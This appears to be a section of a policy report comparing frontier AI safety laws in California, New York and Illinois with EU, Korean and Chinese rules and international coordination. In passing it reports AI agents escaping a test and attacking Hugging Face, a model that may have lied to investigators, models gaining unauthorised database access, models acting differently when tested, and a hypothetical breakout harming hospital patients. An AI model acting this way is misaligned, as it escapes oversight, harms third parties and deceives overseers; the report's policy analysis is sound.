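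A disclosure duty mostly makes developers write down what they already do. The California Legislature gave this as a reason for SB 53, finding that publishing a framework was already an industry practice among the major developers, though not all of them reported consistently. New York repeated the finding. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into ones the public can enforce.

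If existing practice explains the spread, the parts of SB 53 closest to it should have changed least when other states adopted them, and for the most part they did. New York and Illinois adopted the ten framework topics almost word for word, while penalties and whistleblower rules varied. Incident reporting fits less well, because developers had no general habit of reporting accidents to state governments. Yet all three laws require it, and New York and Illinois shortened California's deadline. The small amount of work involved may explain this better than existing practice does, since an incident report can be short and plain, and a well-run developer may never have to write one.

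An audit costs more than a disclosure and exposes more information. It also requires trained auditors, standards for them to apply, a secure way to show them confidential information, and a rule about who pays for their mistakes. A legislature cannot create these just by copying another jurisdiction's law.

#### Standards and liability

In its letter opposing SB 813, the Business Software Alliance (2026) makes the most detailed case against rushing into audit rules. It argues that methods of auditing AI still differ with the system, the risk and the purpose, so a state that approves auditors now may lock in poor methods. It also objects that SB 813 does not require auditors applying for approval to have completed a minimum number of assessments, hold a recognised accreditation or have their methods independently validated. It would prefer governments to build on international standards. One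 joint committee has already published more than 20 of these for AI.

The alliance represents companies that might have to pay for audits, and it prefers risk assessments that companies carry out on themselves, which would leave them in control of the results. But its point about standards also applies to Illinois, where the law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for checking a company's accounts, but auditors have much less to follow when judging whether a developer has dealt properly with the risk of losing control of a model, and two competent auditors could disagree.

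Companies worry about liability even when audits are voluntary. The alliance fears that if courts may consider an audit, companies will feel obliged to have one in case somebody sues. It asked the legislature to state that the lack of an audit could not by itself prove negligence, but the final law contains no such statement. Illinois avoids much of this problem by giving private individuals no right to sue under its Act. However, the Act sets no penalty for an auditor that misses an obvious violation, so an auditor that does so risks mainly its reputation.

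#### Who would do the work

In the best-documented outside investigation so far, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined what OpenAI's agents had done in the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web reports that the work took six days rather than the planned two. The investigation covered about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, far too many for people to read, so the investigators used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read them.

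This used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them.

Any company that Illinois requires to be audited could probably afford this without a gift from OpenAI, since $400,000 is less than 0.1% of its revenue. The shortage of people is more serious, because it forced the investigators to rely on a tool made by the company they were investigating. An Illinois audit would be easier in some respects, since checking a developer's records against its promises takes less work than reconstructing an attack. But a thorough auditor would also need to examine test results and incident logs, which could be as long as the records the investigators had to review.

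Illinois developers may also have to choose their first auditors before California has approved any, because California has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for a competent auditor and the Illinois audit duty begins the same day. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

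Illinois passed the audit duty despite these obstacles, which the legislature postponed by eighteen months. They may still determine whether the audits are any good. Illinois has the wording and the legal duty, but not yet the institutions to carry it out.

### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the public still knows little about how well developers have complied. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized, aggregated summaries of them, and the attorney general will do the same for whistleblower reports. Outsiders can read the developers' frameworks, but the law doesn't assign anyone to assess them.

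An early dispute over California's SB 53 shows why disclosure may not be enough without an audit. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. If the group was right, OpenAI had broken SB 53. OpenAI denied the accusation and disputed the group's reading of the framework. An outside auditor with access to the company's records could have given an informed opinion on who was right. Under SB 53, the question stays open unless the attorney general takes OpenAI to court.

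Singer and colleagues point out that since SB 53 passed, models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, but SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident may prevent this.

### Is the gap real?

The framework laws in three American states are weak evidence about how rules spread between countries, and they are closer to one success than to three separate ones. The states share a legal system, a language and many of the same companies and campaigners, and their drafters plainly worked from one document. For example, the New York and California laws both include the hope that AI will help prevent wildfires, and it is more likely that somebody reused California's text than that the two governments reached the same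 view independently.

Evidence from other jurisdictions also suggests that disclosure duties spread more easily than audit duties, but there are few cases. South Korea took part of its frontier rule from SB 1047 but left out the bill's yearly audits. Japan's planned penalties rely on reports and government orders. The EU code calls for both a framework and outside testing, which suggests that audit and disclosure duties can spread together when a regulator with its own experts backs them.

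American lawmakers have had several chances to adopt an audit duty, but only Illinois has done so. SB 1047 combined a written safety plan with yearly audits in 2024, so lawmakers met both ideas at the same time. New York then had an audit duty in its drafts but, as MultiState reports, dropped it from the final law. In Illinois, a separate bill by Representative Daniel Didech, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, also proposed audits of large developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes Illinois as part of a broader shift from disclosure to independent verification. On that view, other states will follow in time, and audits might look unpopular only because they are newer. The history only partly supports this explanation.

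A better version of the argument from timing is that disclosure has to come first, whatever legislators think of audits, because an auditor needs something to check. In Illinois, the auditor will check the developer against its published framework. New York's law already has the same framework duty, so the state could add Illinois's few paragraphs on audits if the first reports in 2028 are useful, but it will have a good reason not to if they are expensive and full of redactions.

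### The threat from Washington

Under the doctrine of pre-emption, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. But the Trump administration and leading Republicans still wanted states to pause regulating AI when Newsom signed SB 53 almost three months later, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025).

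On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome AI laws, and asked for a draft federal law that would override those laws. The order could not cancel any state law by itself, since only Congress or the courts can do that.

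All three statutes contain provisions that reflect this conflict. California's does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. All three let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equally strict federal rule. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if the federal rule also requires comparable audits. That clause would prevent Illinois from treating a weaker federal law as equivalent, but Congress could still override the audit duty.

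It is harder to say whether the threat of pre-emption made the laws less demanding. In the same month as the executive order, New York's Governor Hochul agreed to replace most of the RAISE Act with the text of California's SB 53. A shared text weakens the main argument for pre-emption, which is that companies face a patchwork of state rules. But Hochul's stated objection was to vague duties, developers had been lobbying against the bill for months, and SB 53 was already undemanding before the order was issued.

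Illinois added the most demanding duty of the three states seven months after the order, which is the clearest evidence against a strong effect. Pritzker presented the law as a step towards national rules that Congress had failed to write, according to the Springfield Business Journal. *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (MLex, 2026) reports that Newsom also called for national regulation when he signed the two audit bills. Both governors were using state law partly to show Congress what a federal law might contain, which gives them a reason to keep the texts similar and some freedom to add to them.

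### Is disclosure enough?

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point". Bailey argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is a good argument against a law that prescribes particular safety tests, which may be out of date within a year. It is weaker against an audit like Illinois's, because the auditor applies the developer's own current framework, which the developer can update at any time.

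Singer and colleagues also defend disclosure as a first step, but expect more rules to follow. They argue that governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence needed for later rules. They describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims.

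That description makes SB 53 sound stronger than it is. Under the law, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has no power to inspect developers or test their models. Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they can lawfully use none. SB 813 will help to supply evaluators, but only Illinois requires developers to use them. The report's contributors also have close ties to its subject. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group whose approach SB 53 follows, and has since joined Anthropic.

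Other critics think that verification would not be enough either. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was worried that Congress might model a federal law on California's. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that standards, verification and transparency may all move too slowly in an emergency. If a report revealed an imminent catastrophe, the government would need experts with a plan and the legal authority to act on it.

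SB 53 gives California's officials no such authority. A developer could publish a framework that has no stopping rule, find that its new model was dangerous, describe the danger accurately in its report and still legally release the model. An Illinois auditor who examined the same release would have to report that the developer had complied.

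## What do these patterns mean for international coordination?

Few countries are home to a frontier developer, so which governments adopt a safety rule matters more than how many do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five, and the obvious candidates are all American. If fifty governments without such a developer copied California's SB 53, they would gain little beyond safety frameworks that anyone can already read online. A similar law in China would apply to several companies that no frontier law at home now covers.

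### Which developers the rules reach

| Home | Leading developers | Binding frontier rules at home | Main binding rules from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft | State laws only: California now, New York from 2027, Illinois from 2028 | The EU's systemic-risk duties; South Korea's Article 32 if a model meets its three conditions |
| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI | None like California's; security assessments and labels for public services | The same EU and Korean duties, if the developer serves those markets with a large enough model |
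| EU | Mistral | The AI Act's systemic-risk duties | South Korea's Article 32, on the same conditions |
| South Korea | LG, SK Telecom | Article 32, though no Korean model had reached its threshold when Park wrote | The EU's duties, on the same conditions |
| Canada and Japan | Cohere; Sakana AI, SB Intuitions | None yet; Japan has a bill in draft | The EU's and South Korea's duties, on the same conditions |

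California, New York and Illinois regulate the same few companies, so the second and third laws covered hardly any new developers. The EU covers more developers because its threshold is lower and its duties apply to any model on the European market. It left these duties unchanged when it delayed its high-risk rules, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

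China's binding rules deal mainly with the content AI services provide to the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could sway public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, so they do not cover the risks from internal use that SB 53 addresses. Chinese scholars drafted a general AI law in 2024, but Park thinks it is unlikely to be adopted.

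Foreign laws can apply to a Chinese developer that sells abroad, but a regulator may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no local office or assets. Several Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A firm in Ohio can download them, remove the model's safeguards and run it on its own computers without dealing with the developer.

### How equivalence clauses work

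Where several laws cover the same developer, an equivalence clause can spare it from doing the same work twice. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains how the clauses in the three American state laws work:

1. A state agency identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state's requirement, or stricter.
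2. A developer that wants to rely on the federal standard files a declaration with the state.
3. As long as the developer follows the federal standard, the state treats it as meeting the matching state duty.
4. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also breaks state law.

California and New York accept a federal substitute only for incident reports, while Illinois also accepts one for frameworks and audits. Congress has not yet passed a law that would clearly qualify. The most likely candidate is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four bipartisan cosponsors on 23 July 2026, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

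None of the three clauses covers foreign rules or those of other U.S. states, so a developer that has reported an incident to the EU and New York still has to report it to California.

South Korea's clause, Article 34(3), covers the duties on high-impact AI, such as risk management and human oversight. A company that has taken equivalent measures, which the government specifies by decree, counts as having met these duties. So far the decree has drawn on other Korean laws, such as those on transport. Article 34(3) doesn't limit the measures to Korean ones, so a future decree could probably accept an EU conformity assessment or an international standard.

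The clause does not cover Article 32, the frontier duty. But the minister decides how developers submit their results under that article, and could accept a form that other governments also use. That would still be much narrower than an adequacy decision, in which the EU accepts another country's whole system of data protection.

### One incident under several laws

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI told the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, about the incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts this with recent doubts about whether American state laws are suited to such events.

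Suppose that in a similar incident in 2028, a developer's agents break out of a test and disable a hospital network in Lyon, injuring two patients. The developer finds out on 6 March and stops the agents the same day, so nobody is still in danger. The developer has signed the EU's code of practice, and its model is above every compute threshold.

| Where | Latest date for the first report |
|---|---|
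| EU | Probably 11 March, since the code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 8 March if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure |
| New York and Illinois | 9 March |
| California | 21 March |
| South Korea | No date in the Act for a single accident; the developer submits the results of its risk management to the minister |
| Japan | No duty under the present law; the planned bill would create one |

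The facts of an incident are the same in every jurisdiction: which model was involved, what it did, who was hurt and how the developer stopped it. With a shared form, the developer would write them down once and add a page for anything that only one regulator asks for. The OECD's 2025 reporting framework, which has 29 criteria, could be the basis for such a form. The developer would save some of its lawyers' time, but that is a small expense for such a company. Regulators would gain more, because they could compare reports and notice, for example, that agents from two developers had escaped in the same way.

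Under mutual recognition, California would accept the report filed in Brussels as if the developer had filed it in Sacramento. This would remove the duplicate filings, but the two governments would still disagree about what counts as an incident. CSIS finds that the EU counts disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental damage as serious harm, whereas the American laws concentrate on mass casualties and billion-dollar losses. If the agents had disabled the hospital's network without injuring anyone, the EU might well expect a report, but California probably would not.

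Mutual recognition also would not settle what happens after a report is filed. The Commission can demand documents and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which goes far beyond California's powers. Governments would also have to trust each other with secrets. A useful report on how the agents broke in might help someone else repeat the attack, so California may not want to share it with every government that uses the form.

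### Lessons from chemicals and banking

Under the OECD's 1981 decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data, a member government must accept chemical safety test results from another member country if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. Before the decision, a company selling a pesticide in ten countries might have had to repeat the same animal experiments for several of them.

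The decision binds the OECD's members, but countries also had practical reasons to comply. Each country inspects its own laboratories, and experts from other countries check those inspections. If a government's inspections are poor, others can refuse its laboratories' data, which would hurt its chemical exporters. Inspection mattered because American officials had found in the 1970s that Industrial Bio-Test, a large commercial laboratory, had faked results. Countries outside the OECD, including India, Brazil and South Africa, later joined because their laboratories and exporters would benefit. In 2019 the OECD estimated that the system saved governments and companies more than €309 million a year.

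AI lacks most of what makes this possible. A chemical is the same substance in every laboratory, but a developer can change its model between tests, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The OECD has detailed guidelines for testing whether a chemical irritates the skin, but there is no settled test for whether a developer might lose control of a model. Governments could still also keep testing separate from the decisions based on it. For example, South Korea and the EU could accept the same evaluation of a model's hacking ability and make different decisions about its release.

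Banking regulators went further and agreed on a common limit. In 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed and left foreign banks with losses, central bankers from the Group of Ten rich countries set up a committee in Basel. Its 1988 accord called on banks to hold capital, which absorbs losses, equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. The committee has no legal authority, yet more than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard.

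Much of the pressure came from the United States and Britain, whose regulators agreed on a joint capital standard in January 1987. This raised the prospect that they would apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. Japanese banks were expanding abroad with relatively little capital and needed access to both cities. Smaller countries followed partly because lenders and investors came to see the standard as a sign that a bank was sound. Since 2012 the committee has also put pressure on members by publishing assessments of how they apply its rules. After it rated the EU "materially non-compliant" in 2014, however, the EU kept several of the exceptions that had led to the rating.

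Bank supervisors could calculate a capital ratio from audited accounts, and they already had the power to inspect banks. AI regulators have no comparable measure of safety, and few can inspect a developer. Incentives also differ, because a bank with more capital may find it easier to borrow, while a developer that spends longer on testing may lose customers to a faster rival. Basel also shows the risk of relying on a single number. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks built up assets that the rules treated as safe, including mortgage securities that turned out to be risky.

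The United States could put similar pressure on foreign AI developers, since its market is valuable and it hosts most of the leading companies, but it has no federal standard for frontier AI to apply to them. The EU has such a standard and a large market, but only one of the leading developers is based there.

### What the existing channels oblige anyone to do

| Channel | Who takes part | What it binds them to do |
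|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | European states and others, including Japan and the United States, have signed | States that ratify it must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies use AI |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, including the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and South Korea, but not China | Nothing; they compare methods and run joint tests |
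| International technical standards | National standards bodies, including those of the US and China | Nothing directly, but trade law gives the standards some weight |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | France and a small group of governments and companies | Nothing enforceable |
| UN Secretary-General's call, November 2026 | Addressed to all countries | Nothing yet |

The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty of the five. It opened for signature in September 2024 and takes effect once five signatories, at least three of them Council members, have ratified it. Governments may either apply its rules directly to private companies or address the risks from companies' AI by "other appropriate measures", so two countries that ratify it can regulate their developers quite differently. It exempts activities that protect national security and contains no duties aimed at frontier models. A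 conference of the parties reviews how governments apply it, but no court enforces it.

The safety institutes, by contrast, have technical staff but no legal authority, so they depend on developers for access to models. CSIS reports that the American institute, CAISI, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release. A company can decline to sign such an agreement. The institutes' work could still be valuable later, since they are best placed to write the shared test methods that mutual acceptance would need.

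Technical standards can gain legal force indirectly. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. Park recommends that legislatures use such standards when they want flexible rules, instead of writing vague legal duties. Standards bodies also bring together American and Chinese experts, which few other channels do. But their existing AI standards mostly describe how an organisation should manage risk, without specifying how much risk is acceptable.

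#### The Paris Call

The Paris Call is the newest of these texts and the most specific about frontier models. In the full text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments and companies promise common evaluation methods, a shared public collection of tests and results, and better arrangements for reporting incidents. Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use. This commitment partly revives an idea that had failed in legislation. According to CSIS, none of the newer state bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan kept the shutdown requirement of SB 1047.

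It may have returned because it is no longer enforceable. The text sets no penalties, and many of its commitments are cautiously worded. Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and on incident reporting the signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and reports the French group CeSIA's complaint that it lacks enforcement power.

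Even the list of signatories is uncertain. The Dutch government names nine governments and nine companies. Stanciuc, writing for The Next Web on the same day, counted six governments and ten companies. Stanciuc's list leaves out Japan, the UK and Sierra Leone but includes the Japanese company Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft appear on both lists, while the United States, China, Google and Meta appear on neither.

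Six weeks earlier, on 29 September, Google and Meta were among six AI companies that agreed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary promise of internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The accord is weak, but it covers more of the leading American developers than the Paris Call does, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

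#### The UN and the G20

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The UN's main advantage over the Paris group is that it includes every country with a frontier developer. But the Secretary-General can only ask, and a year is short for a binding agreement on a subject that the largest powers have barely begun to negotiate.

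The G20 is a smaller forum that also includes the United States and China. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20's 2027 meeting, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). A G20 text would probably be non-binding too, like the AI principles the group endorsed in 2019.

### Compatible laws or a treaty first?

Governments could coordinate by building on national laws that already resemble each other. CSIS finds four duties in all nine of the frontier AI frameworks it compared, including the EU's code and the state bills: write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess the model's risks, and reduce them. Governments could start by aligning the forms and definitions for these duties, and wait to negotiate a treaty until they have some experience enforcing them.

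The United States is having a similar argument about its state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a plan for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would build a federal law from state laws, and warned that it depended heavily on how well officials carried it out. Under the plan, CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and developers could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. An international agreement built from national laws would have the same weakness, because a government with an understaffed regulator could meet every formal requirement and check very little.

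Supporters of a treaty can answer that similar national laws will never produce a limit on AI development. A government can require its developers to publish documents without putting them at much of a disadvantage, even if other countries don't, but making them slow down while foreign rivals continue is riskier. They can argue that governments will therefore accept real restraints only together, and that a treaty that waits for national laws to converge will come too late.

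This is right about limits, but it does not show that a treaty could come first. Negotiators would need agreed measurements and inspectors whom both sides trust, and hardly any country has these yet. MIRI, a research institute worried about the premature development of superintelligence, makes a related point in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, which discusses a US Senate bill for mandatory evaluations of advanced AI. It admits that the bill would not prevent premature superintelligence, but argues that domestic institutions would make the United States more credible in international negotiations. National laws therefore seem useful preparation for a treaty, even for those who think only a treaty will be enough.

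Governments may also benefit from keeping their laws different. Nobody yet knows whether Illinois's audits will find more than the EU's model evaluations, or whether Japan's planned system of government orders will work better than either. If every government adopted SB 53 now, they would all share its narrow definition of an incident and its ageing compute threshold, and have no alternatives to compare them with. Crum makes this experimentalist argument, which applied to frontier models works only if governments can compare results. They would therefore need common incident forms and test methods, even if their laws imposed different duties. The argument is also less convincing for catastrophic risks, because there may be no chance to learn from a failed experiment.

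### Could copied rules support limits on development?

In autumn 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed restraints that go well beyond disclosure. In September he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, for democratic governments and industry to control the pace of development together, and for safety talks between the United States and China. In November he outlined a law based on five principles, set out in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*:

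| Proposal | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Safety frameworks and model reports in California, New York and Illinois; the EU's systemic-risk duties |
| Testing and audits | Illinois's compliance audits; independent evaluations under the EU's code |
| Evaluators embedded in companies | None |
| A speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors | None |
| Pacing the frontier as a whole | None |

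The speed limit would make a developer wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. To enforce it, officials would have to know when a developer had finished a model, how much stronger it was and what work it was then doing. Existing rules help a little with the timing, since developers already have to track their training compute. To judge how much stronger the model was, officials would need an agreed measure of capability, such as the perplexity score OpenAI has suggested. It would be almost impossible to check from published documents what work the model was doing, because that work happens inside the company.

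Embedded evaluators are meant to fill that gap. Constantin describes them as having desks, badges, company laptops and access close to that of internal risk staff, with freedom to publish their findings. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue, in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, that governments can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. They may be right about the method, but somebody would still need the legal power to act on an evaluator's findings.

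Governments have been reluctant to create that power. The White House's order of June 2026, for example, made pre-release government reviews voluntary. The duties that have spread require developers to write, publish and report, and none makes them wait. Copied rules could therefore supply records for a system of limits, but their spread gives little reason to expect governments to copy limits too.

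In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a framework that would let the US government block or delay a dangerous deployment, Quartz (2026) reports. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. An American company has thus proposed using the EU's compute threshold in US law, along with the kind of spending test that critics of compute thresholds prefer.

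Limits also need wider coverage than disclosure rules. Californians can still learn something from American developers' safety frameworks even if Chinese developers publish none. But if a developer builds two much stronger models a year and has to wait 60 to 90 days after each, it spends four to six months of the year waiting, while a rival outside the system loses no time. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this wait to itself. One would expect a shorter wait from a company whose competitors have not agreed to stop.

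Competition law restricts American developers from agreeing among themselves to slow down. Amodei has asked Washington to mediate such discussions or permit them through a narrow exemption. His proposals also lack political support, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that they were poorly received outside Anthropic. Some of the suspicion is understandable, since a leading company would benefit from a law that slowed its competitors more than itself.

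### Export controls as leverage

Amodei wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Cooperation has begun on a small scale, and in his November essay Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. Export controls are a stronger tool, and in June 2026 the United States first applied them to AI models themselves.

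On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The stated concern was that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use the models, according to a Reuters report cited in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off both models for all customers, including Americans, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports.

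Within weeks, the department relaxed the order to let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to approved organisations and their foreign employees. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, this was the beginning of a system in which Washington controls the release of frontier models. A trade law had thus given the government more power over the two developers than any American AI statute does.

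In principle, such control could supply the reward that the EU AI Act lacks. The United States could offer access to its best models to countries that protect them from theft, report incidents and hold their own developers to similar rules. Governments might then tighten their AI laws for the same reason that Japan and South Korea tightened their privacy laws.

The June order offered no such bargain. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared, so other countries had no conditions to meet. LawAI objects that the government has been relying on legal powers that were not designed for frontier AI and give the affected company no due process. The order also treated allies and rivals alike. Under its terms, Anthropic would have needed a licence even for a tester at a British or Japanese safety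 institute, which would undermine the cooperation on evaluation that the institutes' network exists to promote.

In August, Ha Jung-woo, the new vice-chairman of South Korea's presidential AI council, cited the order on Mythos and warned that controls on the best models could return at any time. He argued that South Korea therefore had to keep its ability to build its own frontier models (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Other governments could reach the same view, or turn to Chinese models that they can download and keep. Either response would make coordination harder, because more frontier AI would come from developers that current American and European rules reach only weakly.
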